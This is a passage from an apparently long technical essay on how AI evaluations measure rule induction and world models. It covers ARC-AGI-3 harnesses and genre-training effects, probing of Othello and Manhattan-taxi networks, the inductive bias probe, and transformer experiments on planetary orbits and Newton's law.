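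However, the adapter scores are now so high that they barely separate the best models, and each company's adapter is different. A better comparison would state the game's rules in the prompt, which is the control suggested for the letter-string problems. If a model with the Standard harness scored only 70% even with the rules, the missing 30 points would come from memory or planning, not induction.

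### Harnesses built for the games

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. Schema, built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that, with Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%.

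| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

For the last figure only, if a game scored below 80, the team ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This raises the average even if the second setting is no better than the first, because some runs go well by luck. Anyone who designs a harness also has access to the public games.

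Still, Schema makes a wrong rule easier to detect. If the program predicts that a block will stop at a wall and the block passes through it, the failed prediction shows that the program needs changing. A program that also predicted the moves of later levels correctly would be much better evidence of a found rule than a low action count. As in INDUCTION, it would be a stated rule that a machine can check, but here the solver also has to choose the evidence.

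To test the risk of tailoring a harness to known games, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The technical report concludes that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

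This example is less clear than the report suggests, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. Unless they knew the variant from elsewhere, their harness did transfer to one new game and failed on another. The result still shows that a high score on one game is a poor guide to performance on the next, and that a model with no score may need only a different way of working.

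The Duke harness let the model search its past observations with Python code. One of its designers, Alexis Fox, later won first place in the competition's paper track with co-authors for a method that gives the model a complete record of the game and lets it search that record with code. Chollet's rule would exclude such a harness from the official scores if its designers made it for ARC-AGI-3, even though a searchable record contains no hints about the games. For measuring induction, the information a harness adds matters more than which benchmark it was made for. An instruction to look for a target picture in the corner, for example, supplies part of the answer.

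### Partial rules and familiar games

In May 2026, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 runs and the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, but both had learned something about the games. In the painting game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint to copy the picture. In another game, cn04, it learned by step 23 to rotate a piece and then place it, but it pursued the wrong target and began tracking a progress bar that did not exist.

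Opus 4.7 had found some of the rules of both games, but the scoring gives no credit for this unless it leads to a completed level. Benchmark designers could measure such partial knowledge by pausing the game and asking the model to predict the grid after a given action. They could ask about the goal separately.

The models also misidentified unfamiliar games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. In ls20, which involves combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 suggested the game might be a version of Breakout and identified an object in the middle as the ball. This is like answering a shuffled-alphabet problem with the next letter of the ordinary alphabet. The error is worse in a game, because a player who assumes there is a ball and paddle will choose moves that test the wrong idea. The harness may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's errors, if it did not give the model access to its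 reasons for rejecting an earlier guess.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. If so, many low scores would be false fails, like those o3 produced when it misread ConceptARC's pictures. ARC Prize disagrees because Opus 4.6 could solve the TR87 variant from the same text grids. But the Duke harness let the model process the grids with code, so that result isn't decisive. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter is better evidence, because the adapter changes what a model retains but not how it perceives the grids. Perception can't have been a serious obstacle for Astra, though it may have been for weaker models.

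The successful runs contain more explicit rules. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. According to ARC Prize, Astra described game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A short description that lets a model plan in an unfamiliar level is good evidence that the model has found at least part of the rule. Since the games are programs, translating the descriptions into code and comparing their predictions with the real game could strengthen this evidence.

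### Training on a genre of puzzle

Hiding the games does not stop developers from training a model on many similar ones, as ARC Prize suspects they did for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Developers of Opus 5 and later models could study ARC-AGI-3's format before they finished training. ARC Prize says it wants official scores to reflect systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

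Some evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the Fable models about 20%. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move. It had seen only the opening position, so it must have relied heavily on knowledge of similar puzzles. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although Witness can't show which data Anthropic used.

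The narrower gain is weak evidence on its own because the two benchmarks use different scales. ARC-AGI-3's squared score makes some improvements look very large. A model that cuts its actions by 60%, from five times the human number to twice the human number, raises its score more than sixfold, from 4% to 25%. The drop below Opus 4.8 is more informative because it happened within one benchmark, but it concerns only one game.

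Knowing a genre changes what a good score means, although it isn't cheating, and people also bring experience of other games. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of synthetic games that a small picture in the corner is usually the target. In cd82 it would find the goal in few actions and score the same as a model that had worked out the goal by experiment. A game where the corner picture was a decoy would be a diagnostic item for genre training, because the first model would probably do worse on it.

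ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones and checked that its games were distinct from one another. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Description length is a sensible measure, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose each separate solution has 100 lines and the two share 90 of them. A joint program needs those 90 lines plus 10 for each game, or 110, which is only 45% shorter than 200. The games would pass as distinct even though a solver that had learned one would already have 90% of the solution to the other.

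## Orbits, street maps and Othello: data generated by a hidden state

Players of ARC-AGI-3 can see the grid that their moves change. An Othello transcript, by contrast, lists the squares where the players put their discs but does not show the board, and a record of a taxi's turns does not include a street map. The position on the board and the taxi's place on the map are hidden states, meaning facts about a process that determine what can happen next but do not appear in the data.

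Researchers can generate sequences from a process whose hidden state they know, train a network only to predict the next item, and then test whether it has recovered the state. They have done this by examining the network's internals, checking its predictions for consistency, and retraining it on new tasks. These methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### Reading an Othello board from a network

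In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many discs, so legal moves are hard to predict without keeping track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to produce legal moves from game transcripts alone. To test whether it had recovered the board state, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state from a network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way). According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they trained 64 probes, one to classify each square as black, white or empty.

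Probes that were small neural networks were accurate, but linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of activations, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. Linear probes worked well when they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The first linear probes had therefore produced a false fail, because the network did represent the board, but relative to that player instead of by colour.

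A probe can also be accurate on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed data generated from two hidden coordinates into networks with random, untrained weights. A linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The coordinates explained only about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained with strong weight decay, but the probe's accuracy did not reveal this difference. Testers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

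A network may learn to represent the hidden state without using it to make predictions. To check this, the Othello researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that a simple linear edit is enough. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) applies the method to networks that solve Rubik's cubes, replacing the cube's state inside the network with another and measuring how often the next move suits the replacement. A higher rate means the predictions depend more on the state.

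### Two checks on taxi routes

One can also test a network without looking inside it, but checking that its next move is legal is not enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect-4 board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, on which two players drop discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a difference appears, so a test has to compare longer continuations.

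They applied this idea to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-west, east". The hidden state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained networks on shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

The compression check uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a square grid, for example, "north, east" and "east, north" end at the same corner, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then checked whether it also gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if even one move did not meet that threshold.

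The distinction check uses two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal from the first state but not from the second, and recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route but not after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that match real differences on the map.

The next table also shows what happened when the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other random legal moves, as if the taxi had met a detour. The replacements always left a possible route to the destination.

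| Training routes | Next move legal | Intersection readable by probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

Without detours, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. An untrained network scored 3% on next moves and 10% with the probe, so random features can't explain the high figures in the second and third columns.

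Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

Othello networks showed a similar contrast. One trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although both did well on the older tests. When 10% of the moves were replaced, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed valid, compared with only 5% of the championship network's. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship transcripts contain little evidence about what the rules allow.

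This also makes some of the low scores harder to interpret. A network trained on shortest paths has had no examples of taxis taking legal but wasteful turns, so it may give such a turn a probability below 1% even if it has the right map. The distinction check would count that as a failure. The compression check is strict in another way. Suppose a network classifies only one move in a thousand differently after the two routes, and the 30 continuations have 20 moves each. It would then classify all 600 moves the same way only 55% of the time. The random-walk network scored 100% when the continuations were one move long, so its 0.50 may reflect rare disagreements rather than a badly wrong map.

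### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the network chose the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. They could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had not used to fit the probe.

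Most of the network's illegal moves happened because it lost track of the taxi's position. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they can interfere with one another, especially when the signal for the true position is weak. That signal was weakest late in a ride when the taxi was still far from its destination. This was rare in training, where rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test. Detours cause the same problem by repeatedly sending the taxi the wrong way.

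The compression check had not detected this difference. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed because of errors that began later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

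Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on the detour test from 63% to 72%. Losing track of the position therefore explains some of the failures, but many remained. The random-walk network's low score was largely a false fail if the rule is only the street map. But if the rule also includes keeping track of the taxi on any legal route, the network had learned that rule only for rides like those in its training data.

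In the networks trained on shortest paths, however, fewer than one in five intersections were reliably readable by the same measure, and almost none of the rides survived the hardest detours. The 2024 checks therefore produced a sensible ranking of the three networks, but the wrong explanation of why the best one failed.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing how a network learns a new task from a few examples. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a lot from a few measurements, and a network that has recovered the hidden state should likewise use it when examples are scarce. The test measures the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others.

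For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, so that any two sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They retrained a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its predictions for others. They then repeated this with new labels, always starting from the original network, until they had 100 retrained copies. A board with no labelled example has no correct answer, so they did not score accuracy. They measured whether the predictions followed the state, using two quantities:

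R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)) | φ(x_i) = φ(x_j) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)) | φ(x_i) ≠ φ(x_j) ]

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) is the prediction for x after retraining on dataset D. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high when inputs with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high when inputs with different states often get different predictions.

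Suppose the hidden state is whether a light is on. The light starts off, P means pressing the switch, and W means waiting. The inputs WW and PP leave the light off, while PW and WP leave it on. Each dataset gives the label a for WW and the label b for WP, where a and b are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The solver has to extend these labels to PP and PW.

| Solver | WW (off) | PP (off) | PW (on) | WP (on) | R-IB | D-IB |
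|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the light | a | a | b | b | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses only the last symbol | a | b | a | b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Checks for any press | a | b | b | b | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the same answer | a | a | a | a | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses each time | random | random | random | random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The solver that uses only the last symbol makes the same prediction for WW and PP only when a = b, which happens in half the datasets. The same is true of PW and WP, so R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs with different states, two (WW with PW, and PP with WP) always get the same prediction, and the other two do so half the time. The average agreement is 0.75, so D-IB is 0.25.

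The last two rows show why both measures are necessary. Giving every input the same answer produces a perfect R-IB, and guessing produces as high a D-IB as tracking the light. Even the ideal solver gets a D-IB of only 0.5 because the two states receive the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, the rescaled scores are 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB.

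They tested networks on Othello and on a simpler task with five positions on a line, where the moves are left, right and stay. The table gives rescaled scores for two of the five designs they tested. "Untrained" means the network started the retraining with random weights.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
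| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained networks' top prediction was a legal Othello move more than 99% of the time, but their scores for using the board were much lower. The networks tended to group boards that allow the same moves. For the trained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to output the board itself, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. That set is enough to predict a legal next move, but a network has to know more about the board to predict moves further ahead.

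In randomly chosen Othello games, two sequences usually lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could get a high R-IB by comparing lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all contained the same ten moves.

However, training on game sequences seems to have taught the transformer something useful about the Othello board, even though its R-IB and D-IB suggest otherwise. Training left R-IB unchanged and lowered D-IB, but when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. D-IB may partly explain this mismatch, because it penalises a solver for assuming that similar boards have similar labels. A person who could see every disc might make the same assumption, which would be wrong for random labels but right for most questions anyone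 would ask about a board.

### Planets and five laws of gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper is about planetary orbits. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

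They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They took the hidden state to be the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so they used a version of the probe that measures degrees of similarity. For each pair of inputs they computed

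Î(x_i, x_j) = −min_h E[ ℓ(h(m_D(x_i)), m_D(x_j)) ],

where ℓ is the error made in predicting one output from the other, and h is the best function for doing so from a permitted set. In the orbit experiment, h left the output unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference, so the value was highest when the two predictions were close. They computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They then grouped the pairs by the oracle's value and averaged the network's value in each group. If the network extended new data as the oracle did, the two would match. They didn't, and the network often gave similar predictions for very different states.

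In a more concrete test, they retrained the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Many of the predicted forces had the wrong size or direction. They also retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different laws. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include the distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time, so the labels were enough for a solver that had the hidden state.

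The five laws are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are not good evidence that the network contained five other laws. All the predictions came from one retrained network, which did not change between samples. The search program had to produce some formula even if no short one fitted, and it could build that formula from sines, cosines and exponentials.

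The data also lacked part of the required state, the planet's mass. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, because a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move. No solver could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal both masses, and it still produced a wrong law. The missing mass is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

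### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how the researchers had set up the network, and they made three changes.

The first concerned the coordinates, each of which the original network received as one of 7,000 symbols. The symbols started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from the data that symbol 3,500 lies next to symbol 3,501. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network could hardly apply a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues found that dividing the coordinates into fewer, wider bins helped, but ordinary numbers worked better.

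With ordinary numbers, small errors built up as the network predicted one position after another, and planets sometimes crashed into the sun. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. But the new network represented the shape of the ellipse, and still did not represent forces precisely.

The third change limited how much of the past the network could see. Newton's law needs only a planet's position and velocity, and two successive positions give a good estimate of both. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the ellipse.

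| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a transformer can learn to compute Newtonian forces, but training it to predict does not always favour that method. The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The usual training objectives also favoured the wrong LSTM for aⁿbⁿ.

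The rounding in the original data probably gave ellipses an even greater advantage. The 7,000 bins covered 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each was about 0.0143 AU wide. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly step by about 0.0145 AU from one week to the next, or roughly one bin. For Jupiter, the change is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Rounding can shift the change calculated from three neighbouring weekly positions by up to two bins, so three positions are too few to calculate the force reliably. A solver would have to combine many positions, as in fitting an ellipse. This helps explain why the network did not need forces to predict orbits. It does not explain why the forces it later predicted pointed the wrong way, since the direction from planet to star follows from the positions alone.

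The reply also has limits. A planet's next position is close to twice its current position minus its previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like that term to predict accurately, so a probe was very likely to find it. The star's mass was the same in every system, which made the force a function of position alone. Liu and colleagues tested their network only with probes, so they did not show that it would pass the retraining test that the original network had failed.

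Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did retrain modified networks, though not Liu's. They gave each network 25 labelled forces per orbit and scored how well its predicted directions matched the true ones, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. A plain network averaged 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own activations would change over time, averaged 0.544. If every prediction had the average score, the error would have fallen from about 70° to 57°. The modifications helped, but the network was still far from Newton's law, and the comparison used only one training run of each network.

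### What retraining can reveal

Retraining changes the network, so a poor result afterwards may not mean that the state was missing before. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), a transformer learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating distances and angles, without receiving their coordinates. A clear world map appeared in its activations. Park then retrained it to handle 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After retraining on angles, the network could use the new cities in all seven tasks, but after retraining on distances, it could use them only for distances. Both versions began with the same map, so a tester who had tried only distances would have underestimated the network.

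The inductive bias probe reduces this risk by averaging over many tasks, but its scores still depend on the retraining. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. Comparing networks under the same procedure is safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single score.

A small experiment with language models gives another reason for caution. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so they failed because they didn't recognise that it applied or didn't carry out the calculation, not because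 they had never learned it. A network trained on orbits could fail for the same reasons.

Probing and retraining therefore test different abilities. A probe can find a state that the network does not use, and retraining can miss a state that the network uses for prediction but not for the new task. Editing the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did, gives better evidence of how the network makes its existing predictions. Retraining is more relevant for anyone who wants to use the network for a new task.

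### Choosing the state in advance

All these methods require the tester to specify the state first, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. R-IB and D-IB are less sensitive to this choice than a linear probe, because they depend only on whether two states are the same. Relabelling the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" would not change either value, as long as both versions also recorded whose turn it was.

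The orbit version lacks this advantage. Its new tasks were linear functions of Newton's variables, which are masses, positions and velocities. A planet's state can also be described by the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. For a star of known mass, each description can be calculated from the other. But a function that is linear in one may be complicated in the other, so a network that used ellipses could do badly on the probe even if it had recovered the state perfectly.

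The simulation makes the choice of Newton's variables more questionable. It left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and the researchers calculated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, according to the paper's appendix. A network that had learned Kepler's rules would give the right answer for every system of this kind. It would have found the generating rule, and the force test would check for a concept that the data did not require. The network's wrong forces do show that it is a poor tool for new problems in physics, which is what the researchers mainly wanted to know.

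A planetary version of the taxi detours could distinguish the two kinds of solver without probes or retraining. Suppose a passing object gives a planet a sudden push halfway through the sequence. A solver that uses Newton's law can predict the new orbit as soon as it has two accurate positions after the push. A solver that fits one ellipse to the whole history will make wrong predictions until most of the old positions have dropped out of its context.
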